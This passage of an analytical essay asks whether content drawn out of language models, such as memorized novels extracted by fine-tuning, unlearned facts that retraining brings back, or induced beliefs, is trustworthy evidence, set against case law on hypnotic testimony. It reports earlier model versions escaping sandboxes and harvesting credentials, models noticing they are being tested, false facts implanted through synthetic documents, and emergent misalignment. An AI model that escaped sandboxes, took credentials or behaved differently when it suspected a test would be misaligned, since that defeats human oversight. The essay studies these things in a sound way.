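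These are some of GPT-4o's results after training on Murakami. The last two columns count only word-for-word matches between a single output and the excerpt it was meant to expand.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest match | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.26% | 72.25% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Testaments* | 5.61% | 37.42% | 31 words | 2 |
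| *Between the World and Me* | 4.82% | 53.76% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Water Dancer* | 5.52% | 33.37% | 23 words | 1 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.19% | 42.95% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.26% | 25.44% | 15 words | 0 |

Atwood wrote the first two books, and Ta-Nehisi Coates wrote the next two. The same fine-tuned model received the same kind of summary for each, yet it produced 551 long matches with *The Handmaid's Tale* and only two with the other Atwood novel. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels could hardly have taught the model a 425-word passage of Atwood. If it had only made the model better at writing fiction, matches with both Atwood novels should have increased about equally. The obvious explanation is that the original model had stored much more of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

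Coverage was similar for authors other than Murakami. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, coverage differed from the Murakami results by an average of only 3 percent. The length of the longest matches varied more, as expected, because it depends on a single output that may contain a long match by chance.

### What the long passages look like

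The longest matches are almost certainly memorized text. After training on other books by Joan Didion, DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 406 consecutive words from a passage about self-respect in *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. The summary in the prompt mentioned cold showers and the use of a paper bag as a cure for crying. The output also includes Waterloo, Napoleon, cricket and the name of the shop on the bag, all exactly where Didion put them, though the summary mentioned none of these.

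This example comes from the first experiment, so repetition of the passage in one of Didion's other books could explain the match. Such repetition cannot explain the long matches in the Murakami experiment.

Other outputs mix stored text with invention. Liu and colleagues asked a fine-tuned GPT-4o to expand a summary of a dinner party in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah*. The output began with invented guests and dialogue, some of which contradicted the novel. When the main character started to speak, it reproduced Adichie's text for about 200 words, then diverged again near the end of the speech.

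The style of the output doesn't show where the real passage begins or ends. The output resembles the hypnotized subject's version of "The Village Blacksmith", in which one genuine line followed several invented ones. In both cases, a reader needs the original to tell the real text from the invented text, and the original is available for published books.

The models also reproduced passages nobody had asked for. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9 percent came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described, compared with 21.1 percent for Gemini and 14.3 percent for DeepSeek. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* turned up in response to 23 different summaries. The unrequested passages tended to resemble the requested one in subject. They were 4.4 times as likely as a random excerpt to fall in the tenth of the book most similar to it.

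This is good evidence that the models were doing more than reassembling words from their prompts. A summary of one scene may include that scene's names and phrases, but it is very unlikely to include twenty consecutive words of another. Liu and colleagues go further and propose that models store books as networks of associated passages. The results fit that proposal, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as a model starting on a familiar phrase and continuing with the words that usually follow it.

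### What the coverage figure counts

Coverage is much weaker evidence than the long passages, because it includes matches as short as five words, and fluent prose contains many of those by chance.

Suppose a novel contains the words "she looked out of the window", and a model that has never seen the novel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing them in any one output. If a tester cuts the book into 250 excerpts and collects 100 outputs for each, there are 25,000 outputs in total. The probability that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.9999^25,000, or about 92 percent, so the phrase will probably count as covered even though the model never stored it.

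GPT-4o's coverage of *The Love Hypothesis* reached nearly 43 percent, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 17 words. Some of the short matches may be fragments of stored text, but the coverage figure doesn't show how many.

Cooper and colleagues cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu et al., 2026) among several papers that base claims about memorization on matches too short to support them. They object that such papers report how often a model reproduces books it trained on without measuring how often it would reproduce similar books it had never seen.

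The November version of the study cites earlier work by Cooper but not the paper that raises this objection. It does contain two relevant checks. In the first, Liu and colleagues measured coverage between unrelated books by comparing each of the 30 books from the first experiment with three others. Coverage averaged 0.90 percent between the published texts and 11.10 percent between a book and the fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book.

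The second number is the relevant one because it accounts for the enormous amount of text the models generate. It is nearly a third of the 35.24 percent average for the same 30 books. The rest looks like memorization, but the check probably underestimates how much text would match without it. The check uses outputs generated from summaries of an unrelated book, with different characters, places and events. A fair control would give the model a summary of the book being scored, and use a book the model had never seen.

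The second check was whether words leaked through the summaries explained the matches. If they did, excerpts with more revealing summaries should produce longer matches. Liu and colleagues compared four measures of how much each summary revealed with the length of the longest match for that excerpt, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. No correlation was larger than 0.082, so each measure accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in match length.

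That helps to answer the complaint about leakage for long matches. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because the calculation uses only the longest match for each excerpt and ignores shorter ones that also count towards the total. On average, the summaries revealed 57 percent of an excerpt's proper nouns, and a name supplied by the summary can easily turn a common four-word phrase into a distinctive five-word match.

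Liu and colleagues also report that the three models largely cover the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between models. They take this as a sign that the models trained on the same books. Shared training data is a likely reason, but some of the correlation would arise without it, because a novel in plain, conversational prose has more common phrases for any model to match than a densely written one.

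Neither check replaces a matched comparison with novels published after the models' training ended. If coverage of those novels averaged 15 percent, the high figures for famous books would still be impressive, but at 35 percent, much of the reported coverage would be an artifact of the scoring. The 400-word passages would be good evidence in either case.

### The control with invented stories

Liu and colleagues also checked whether any training on turning summaries into stories would have the same effect. They fine-tuned the models on 5,736 short stories, the same number of examples they used for Murakami. Another model had written these stories under the made-up author name Joann Barrera. They then tested the fine-tuned models on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

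| Model | Coverage after invented stories | Longest match | Coverage after Murakami | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18 words | 72.25% | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 64 words | 70.75% | 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 90 words | 50.60% | 244 words |

Liu and colleagues' abstract for the ICML machine learning conference describes this as "near-zero extraction". That is fair for GPT-4o's long matches, since its longest match was 18 words both before and after the training. But its coverage tripled, from 6.26 to 19.4 percent, so coverage evidently reflects something besides long-passage recall, perhaps a more novelistic style or names borrowed from the summaries.

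The 19.4 percent is also a rough baseline for the lower scores in the main experiment. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o's coverage of Han Kang's *Human Acts* was 25.44 percent, with no match longer than 15 words. That is only six points above the score for the invented stories, which was measured on a different book. The comparison is loose because books differ in predictability, but it would be rash to say that GPT-4o had memorized a quarter of *Human Acts*.

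The "near-zero" description has a different problem for Gemini and DeepSeek, because the study's tables use GPT-4o as the starting point for all three models. The matches of 64 and 90 words are too long to be accidents, and invented stories about other people could not have taught the models Atwood's sentences, so the text was probably already in the weights. But the matches do not show that the invented stories brought it back, since Gemini and DeepSeek might have produced those passages before any fine-tuning.

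Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, however, worked about as well as fine-tuning on copyrighted ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings back stored books when the model already saw the fine-tuning text in its original training. That training surely included Woolf's novels but supposedly not the invented stories.

But Woolf's writing also differs from the invented stories because it is real literary prose, and practice at producing such prose may be what lets the model reproduce other literary prose. To separate the two explanations, a tester could fine-tune on good novels published after the model's training ended. If those worked as well as Woolf's writing, prior exposure to the fine-tuning text would not be necessary. Both explanations are compatible with fine-tuning reviving stored text, so the dispute over why the method works leaves open only how widely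 it would work.

The control also used only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, which is among the books the models reproduced most. It would help to see the same comparison for a dozen books, including some the models barely reproduced.

### Looking at an earlier copy

The most direct way to show that a text was in a model before fine-tuning is to find it in the base model, which is the model after its initial training but before it is taught to follow instructions. Outsiders can't do this fully with GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base model. Meta released the weights of both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that, like GPT-4o, is no longer current.

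Liu and colleagues measured coverage at three stages of Llama's training:

| Stage | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After fine-tuning on summaries and excerpts | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model produced unbroken covered stretches of up to 2,680 words. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests as an assistant would, cut coverage sharply, and fine-tuning then restored much of it. The pattern was the same for two French novels.

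This sequence is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning revives stored text. The base model had the text before anyone fine-tuned it on summaries, so it can't have learned the text from that fine-tuning. Instruction tuning then made the text harder to bring out without removing it from the weights, which explains why an ordinary user sees so little of the books.

Here, as elsewhere, coverage can include accidental five-word matches. An assistant's prose is often florid and unlike a novelist's, which alone would reduce such matches, so some of the fall and rise may reflect a change of style. The covered stretches can also join matches from several outputs, so the model didn't necessarily write the 2,680 words in one go. Still, a change of style can't explain stretches of that length.

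Courts that exclude hypnotically refreshed testimony often let a witness repeat what someone recorded before the session. A base model is a much better record than Bettye Back's notes on Vickie Rock, because a tester can still give it new prompts. The novelist's expert would do well to request the base model. If it correctly continues the novelist's paragraph but not matched paragraphs it cannot have seen, the expert can prove that the text was stored without using the fine-tuned model.

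If the base model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because base models do not reliably follow instructions and a prompt that works on an assistant may not work on them. A fair comparison needs a reasonable attempt at each stage, and the expert should report every attempt.

A model can also generate stored text that never reaches the user. Gemini often returned an empty response with the book's title and a notice that it had stopped because of "recitation". A separate filter had evidently detected the passage. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books to check outputs against, though digital fingerprints of the passages might serve the same purpose. Either way, the blank response doesn't suggest that the model had no stored text to reproduce.

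### Where the text came from

Finding the text in the base model shows that it was there before fine-tuning, but not which document it came from. Books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (a rank correlation of 0.70). Popular books are also the ones that people quote, excerpt and copy online most often.

Liu and colleagues tested whether scattered copies could account for the matches by searching for the 50 longest matches from each book in two public collections of web text, each containing roughly four trillion tokens. They found no exact copy of about 61 percent of the passages, or of about 90 percent of those longer than 150 words. These figures fell to about 26 and 13 percent when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. Many passages that had seemed missing were in the collections with a different style of quotation mark.

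All but one of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. Liu and colleagues call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the companies trained on complete pirated copies. It is suggestive, but the web collections they searched are not the ones these three companies used, and a book's presence in a pirate library does not show who downloaded it. A novelist will need the company's own records to prove that it copied her book, and not only that the model contains her words.

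### Facts that a developer tried to erase

Developers sometimes want a model to lose something it has learned, such as a private person's address. Unlearning means training a model to stop producing such knowledge, for instance by lowering the probability of the right answers or rewarding wrong ones. Relearning is later training after which the knowledge reappears.

With relearning, it is especially hard to tell whether fine-tuning revived a stored fact or taught it anew, because facts are so short. A 400-word match identifies its source almost by itself, but a model might answer "1957" because it had already stored the date, because it learned the date during fine-tuning, or because it guessed. If a tester retrains the model on the erased facts themselves, correct answers afterward give no evidence about whether the erasure worked.

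Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a way around this, the held-out-facts test. With harmless facts, such as the dates of historical events, it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of facts that the model knows, and train it to unlearn them all.
2. Divide the facts at random into two groups.
3. Retrain the model on the first group only.
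4. Ask it about the second group.

The model is retrained on only the first group of facts. If it can then answer questions about the second group too, the unlearning had hidden those facts without removing them. Deeb and Roger found that this retraining recovered 88 percent of the accuracy that models had before unlearning, for facts learned in their original training. That figure applies to the models and unlearning methods of 2024, and newer versions of both have appeared since, so the design of the test is now more useful than the figure.

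The test works only if the first group of facts gives no clue to the second. A model that relearns when a war began can make a good guess at when it ended. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger also used random, invented birthdays, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. One person's random birthday gives no clue to another's, so in the terms used above, I(Y; D) is zero by construction.

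Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning may look more robust on facts a model learned in a late round of fine-tuning than on facts from its original training. A developer who shows that a method erases invented birthdays fine-tuned into the model may therefore be overstating how well it would erase real knowledge.

A tester should also allow for guessing. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly before unlearning, 30 percent afterwards, and 70 percent of the held-out questions after retraining. It has recovered 70/80, or 88 percent, of its original accuracy. But blind guessing would score 25 percent, which is 31 percent of the original accuracy. Subtracting 25 from both scores gives (70 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 82 percent. The correction is small here, but if the retrained model had scored 35 percent, it would lower the recovery figure from 44 percent to 18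 percent.

A score far below chance after unlearning can also show that a model retains the information. A model without it should answer about a quarter of four-option questions correctly. If the model answers only 5 percent correctly, it is selecting the right answers far less often than chance would predict, so its weights must still distinguish them from the wrong ones.

### How retraining may work

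Retraining can restore an answer without restoring the knowledge in any deep sense. If unlearning mainly trained the model to fail at a certain kind of question, then practice at answering that kind of question, on any subject, might undo the failure, and the form of the retraining data would matter as much as its topic. A tester can check this by retraining one copy of the model on questions about erased dates and another on questions with the same wording about something unrelated, such as the melting points of metals. If both copies recover the held-out dates, the wording caused the recovery. The dates would still have come from the old weights, since melting points contain no information about them.

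Another possibility is that retraining moves the weights back along the path that unlearning took. Let u be the weights after unlearning and w₀ the weights before it. Unlearning moved the model by u − w₀. If retraining then moves it from u to v, the cosine

cos θ = (v − u) · (w₀ − u) / (|v − u| |w₀ − u|)

measures how directly it is heading home. A value of 1 means straight back and 0 means off at a right angle. In a model with a billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.00003, so even a value of 0.05 would be far more than coincidence.

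This measurement requires the original weights, w₀. If the tester also used them to steer the retraining, the steering would carry the erased facts back in from outside, and this contamination would look like revival. The tester should therefore finish the retraining before comparing the weights.

### One fact at a time

Averages of this kind can show whether an unlearning method works, but they are less useful for judging a single fact, because it is hard to predict which facts retraining will bring back.

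Suppose a model is retrained and then tested on 100 held-out questions with four options each. Retraining revives 60 of the facts, and the model guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 right. The tester sees 70 correct answers but can't tell from the answers alone which 10 were lucky guesses. Failures are also ambiguous, because a fact that stays missing may be gone for good, or this particular retraining may not have recovered it.

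Repeating the test helps, and this is possible with a model but not with a witness. The tester can return to the saved copy, divide the facts differently, retrain and ask again. If each run were an independent guess, a model that had not stored a fact would get it right in nine or more of ten runs only about three times in 100,000.

The runs aren't independent, though, because they all start from the same weights. If the correct answer is "1957", a model with a baseless bias toward that answer may be right every time. Shuffling the options won't correct this, since the bias is toward the answer and not its position. A better safeguard is to apply the same retraining to a similar model that never learned the fact. If that model also keeps answering "1957", the first model's repeated success is no evidence that it had stored the date.

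## Why a recovered statement may not be a belief

Suppose an employer screens job applications with a language model, and a sixty-year-old applicant sues for age discrimination after the model rejects her. Her expert questions the model for an afternoon and gets it to write that older workers are slow to learn. This output reveals little about what the model has stored, because any large model has trained on texts that express this opinion and on others that reject it. The applicant offers the output as evidence of how the model judges people, which is a claim about what the model believes.

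### Three tests of belief

To show that the model believes the claim, the expert would have to test whether it holds across contexts, under challenge and in the model's reasoning. She could ask about older workers in many wordings and settings, then dispute the answers, to see whether they change. To test the model's reasoning, she could give it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If it regularly preferred the younger applicant, that would be much better evidence for the lawsuit than an insult about older workers that it produced when pressed.

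Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used tests like these on false facts they had implanted in models. One of these facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked a model to write code for a smart oven, which requires a temperature, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on the temperature only indirectly. They also had a second model argue with it for four turns.

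A model might print "bake at 450°F" in a cake recipe without believing that the temperature is right. It may be repeating a misprint from a cookbook, playing an incompetent chef, or agreeing with a user who insists on the number. It may know that 350°F is usual and use that figure when someone asks for working oven code. A model could come to believe that cakes normally bake at 450°F, but it couldn't know this, because it is false.

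Role-play can be very convincing and still fail these tests. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. The models answered questions about their identity in character 98 percent of the time. The researchers then presented a claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models stood by only 14 percent of false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, compared with 65 percent of true claims that the character would have believed.

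### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers would object to calling anything in a model a belief. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that asking a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next. Unlike people, who can check their beliefs against the world, a bare model only predicts text. He thinks the word "belief" fits better when a model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras or a robot body. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that words have meaning only when used with certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. It still accepts that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs.

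The best reply is that predicting text well may require keeping track of what the text is about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Researchers then trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do represent the world, but they leave open whether models behave consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

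A court can avoid much of this dispute. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough, whatever its internal workings. Schwitzgebel uses "belief*" for belief without commitment to consciousness, and Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs". The three tests don't require consciousness either. The applicant needs to know how the model will treat people, whether or not it has a mind.

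Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well beliefs predict what models do. They gave each model up to 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, that would account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

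log[P_j / (1 − P_j)] = α_j + β_j log[z / (1 − z)],

where P_j is the probability that the model says yes, and α_j and β_j describe how answers to that question depend on z.

They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of capable models, at least for judgments of this kind. It doesn't rule out role-play, because a model that consistently played an anxious doctor would also fit a single z.

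Smolin and Wilder also let two models reason about a case several times and sampled several answers from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. This fits Chalmers's view that quasi-beliefs belong to a particular conversation more than to the model in the abstract. The applicant's expert should therefore use many new conversations, because a single long one may show only what the model came to accept there.

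### Questions that shape the answer

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, is the closest equivalent in models to a hypnotized witness's suggestibility. Sharma and colleagues found it widespread in models trained on human ratings, probably because the raters preferred agreeable answers.

The role-playing Llama models failed to stand by about a third of the true claims they had just made when the reply was "Many experts disagree", which contains no argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, applied more pressure. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five basic claims, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In some conversations they told the model that it was their friend and that friends trust each other. Some of the earlier models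 then accepted that Barcelona was the capital.

Some of the newer models resisted longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which models gave up basic claims or suspended judgment. Because they were searching for such conversations, their examples show what pressure can do but don't establish how often it works. The same is true of Heaton's success in getting ChatGPT to endorse a false confession.

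Wording can also affect a model's decisions when there is no pressure. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is at least 20 percent, that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet gains four points if it wins and loses one if it fails. All three imply the same threshold, 1/(4 + 1). Weaker models changed their threshold with the description and were often more reluctant to act when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models tested hardly changed theirs, which suggests that only some models have this inconsistency.

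The applicant's expert can measure the effect of her own questions by reversing them. Suppose 300 leading prompts produce 12 statements that older workers are slow to learn, and 300 equally leading prompts in the other direction produce 11 statements that they are quick. The 12 statements are then no evidence of belief. If the counts were 60 and 3, the model would clearly be more inclined to say that older workers are slow, but the expert would still have to show that this affects how it treats applications.

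### Demand characteristics and suspected tests

Orne was studying how a researcher's expectations affect subjects long before he testified in *Hurd*. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), he called the cues that reveal an experiment's hypothesis to its subjects "demand characteristics". He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it unless hypnotized. He gave unhypnotized subjects a huge stack of sheets of addition problems and told them to tear up each sheet after finishing it and start the next. They kept going for hours. Afterwards they said it must have been a test of endurance or something similar.

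Orne concluded that subjects want to be useful, so they work out what the experimenter wants and try to provide it. In an earlier experiment, he had falsely told one group of students that a hypnotized person's dominant hand goes rigid. When he later hypnotized volunteers, several from that group developed a rigid dominant hand, while volunteers who had not heard the claim did not show this pattern. He could easily have mistaken the rigidity for a natural effect of hypnosis.

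Models can also pick up such cues, including signs that they are being tested. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from an audit of its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness*, a companion summary, reports that the model also voiced such suspicions about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes this increase more to extra refusals and changes in their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

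This kind of suspicion makes good results harder to interpret. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview escaped from sandboxes (closed environments for running programs) and harvested credentials. *Overview* reports that the final version did these things far less often.

That improvement may reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't alone show that it changed its behavior. Testers need to compare its behavior with and without the cues that raised its suspicion.

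Orne's remedy also applies to models. He described an experiment to people who had not taken part and asked how they would have behaved. If their answers matched the real results, guesswork could explain both. The applicant's expert could show her questions to a fresh copy of the model and ask what answer the questioner seems to want. If the copy's output is "that older workers are slow to learn", the original answer may have been compliance. A sincere answer can also be the expected one, so this check can cast doubt on her evidence but can't refute it.

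### Facts that training implants

Fine-tuning can give a model a false belief that passes most of the tests. Slocum and colleagues did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which works as follows:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true.
2. Have a model generate thousands of varied documents from that world, such as news stories, textbooks and research papers.
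3. Fine-tune the target model on those documents, mixed with ordinary web text.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. For comparison, they wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to persuade it of the same facts.

Both methods got the model to use the false facts in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted model often gave them up, while the fine-tuned model usually defended them and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. Longer reasoning didn't correct the false facts either. In a test, a different model, Qwen3-32B, noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

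The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. One model was trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Whether the model believed the law depends on which of these tests one trusts, and asking a single question would have produced a clear answer and hidden the conflict.

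Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned models were only pretending. They told an ordinary model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly kept to their answers. This is a good reason to challenge a model's answers rather than rely on direct questions.

Tests of the model's internals gave a less clear answer. Standard truth probes, which learn to separate true statements from false ones, tended to classify the implanted facts as true whether they came from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Since the model often abandoned the prompted facts in debate, a probe result is weak evidence of belief by itself. The researchers then trained stricter probes to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. These detected most of them, but missed all the facts about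 events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

If an implanted claim is plausible, questioning and these probes may both fail to reveal that someone implanted it. To find out, a tester would need a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. Implanting a false fact this deeply generally took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. An expert who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples is less likely to give it a deep belief by accident, though she may easily give it a habit of stating the claim.

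In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced such a habit by fine-tuning the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterwards it gave wrong answers to new questions of the same kind. But when they offered it a choice between answers, it still assigned higher probability to the right ones. Someone who read only its written answers would have misjudged what it took to be true.

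Training a model to pass a test of belief can also make the test less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate rose from 9 percent to 86 percent after training on 10,000 other facts. Rewarding the model directly for not mentioning the source raised the rate further, but they warn that it also made the rate less trustworthy, since the model may have learned only not to mention the tags.

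### Knowledge that a model does not state

A model may also fail to state something it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. If five are in the correct order, K is 5/6, or 0.83.

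The study compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a probe of its internal activity. It tested three models of seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, such as who married whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. By this measure, the probe found on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best of the output scores, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

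For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it to the list. If an answer had a 0.3 percent chance of appearing, 1,000 attempts would miss it only about 5 percent of the time. Prompting the model repeatedly would have been useless for these questions, and a tester would have been wrong to conclude that the model didn't know the answers because it never gave them.

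The probe may have preferred the added answer because it looked different from the ones the model had written. A tester could check this by adding a wrong answer that the model had also never produced. If the probe ranked the wrong answer first just as often, the 9 percent would be an artifact. The probe was trained on other questions, so it is unlikely to have learned these answers in training.

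Hidden knowledge of this kind isn't necessarily a belief, because the internal activity may distinguish the right spouse from the wrong ones without affecting anything the model says or does. Still, such knowledge gives the applicant's expert a reasonable argument for looking beyond the model's ordinary answers. A polite statement that age doesn't matter may be as poor a guide to what the model believes as the insult she coaxed out of it.

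### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training on other material, such as bad medical advice. These results raise the question of whether the training revealed malice the model already had or made it malicious.

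The resulting claims look more like beliefs than ordinary role-play does. Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B, using a probe scale that runs from 0 for a typical false statement to 1 for a typical true one.

| Training | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning | Shift towards "true" on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a historical character's answers | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
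| More thorough character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of emergent misalignment, because the 0.28 figure comes from the kinds of claims that shifted most, those denying or praising historical atrocities. Thorough character training also led to slightly more claims being defended, so standing firm under challenge doesn't show whether a model believes a claim or is playing a well-learned role. The misaligned model defended only 35 percent of ordinary truths, which looks more like contrariness than belief.

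People who think the training revealed something already in the model can cite two studies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data drew on the same pattern of internal activity, which was present before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that artificially strengthening single features of this sort made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

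A model that has read about villains can portray one without being villainous, just as a novelist can. The argument that fine-tuning creates bad behavior rather than revealing it rests on what the training examples add. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehavior disappeared, so the apparent bad intent in the original examples must have caused much of it.

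Harmless falsehoods can have a similar effect. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their model on increasingly wrong mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. They also taught it single false facts, either by having it assert the fact or by describing a world in which the fact was true. For 11 of 12 facts, describing such a world caused less misalignment. The model seems to have behaved worst when it learned to assert things it still represented as false. Practice at saying such things may have taught it to act like a liar.

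There are also signs that training changes more than the choice of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly in the same character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the internal direction separating true from false had shifted considerably, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. After ordinary character training, the cosine was about 0.97, meaning the direction had barely changed. A model that had only stopped pretending would not obviously need to change in these ways.

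Fine-tuning on flawed code differs from fine-tuning that revives stored books. Murakami's novels could not have supplied Atwood's sentences, but code offered without warning of its flaws does contain information about the character of whoever wrote it. The model's original weights may supply everything it says as a villain, but the new examples train it to take on that role.

Three further comparisons would help to decide between the two readings:

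- **Other characters.** Fine-tune copies of the model on equally small sets of examples that hint at a kind, timid or pompous author. If a villain emerges from far weaker hints than the others need, the model already leaned that way. If all of them emerge equally easily, the examples made the choice.
- **Ordinary use.** Ask the untouched model the same questions many times, without cues that suggest a test. In the setup that Sturgeon and colleagues used, with 24 questions and 50 answers to each, the models showed no misalignment before the harmful training. If the answers were independent, a true rate above 0.25 percent would be unlikely.
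- **Different reading.** Train two small models from scratch, one of them without stories about villains, then give both the flawed code. If only the model that read the stories turns broadly harmful, they supplied the character.

On present evidence, the original model could already portray a villain, and fine-tuning made it much more likely to behave like one. That tendency is largely a product of the procedure rather than a fact about the model before fine-tuning.

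Asking the fine-tuned model about itself won't settle whether its statements reflect beliefs. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes models that often produced harmful answers but described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful outputs. The applicant would learn more from how the original screening model ranks matched applications than from any output of a fine-tuned copy about older workers.

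## Where the precedent fits language models and where it fails

The argument from precedent has four premises. The first is that courts exclude hypnotically refreshed testimony because hypnosis produces content whether or not it is true. The second is that elicitation has the same effect on models. The third is that nobody can tell the real content from the induced content afterwards, and the fourth is that people trust the result too much. How well these premises hold depends on the claim at issue.

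### Truth and origin

The first premise fairly describes the courts that exclude such testimony, though nineteen American states still took some other approach in 2006. The precedent is harder to apply to models because the court usually wants to know whether the model already held the content, rather than whether a witness's memory is true.

Suppose a model has memorized an old medical textbook that recommends bleeding patients to cure a fever. If heavy prompting brings out the passage, the output is bad medical advice but good evidence of what the model stores. Fine-tuning the same model on a modern textbook might add correct advice that it did not store before, and output repeating that advice would not be evidence of what the original model stored.

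One ground for the hypnosis rulings concerns the origin of the testimony. In *Mack*, the Minnesota court worried that a hypnotized witness might remember things she had never seen or heard. The same worry applies to models, so the precedent fits them best as a rule about where content came from.

### What elicitation can create by itself

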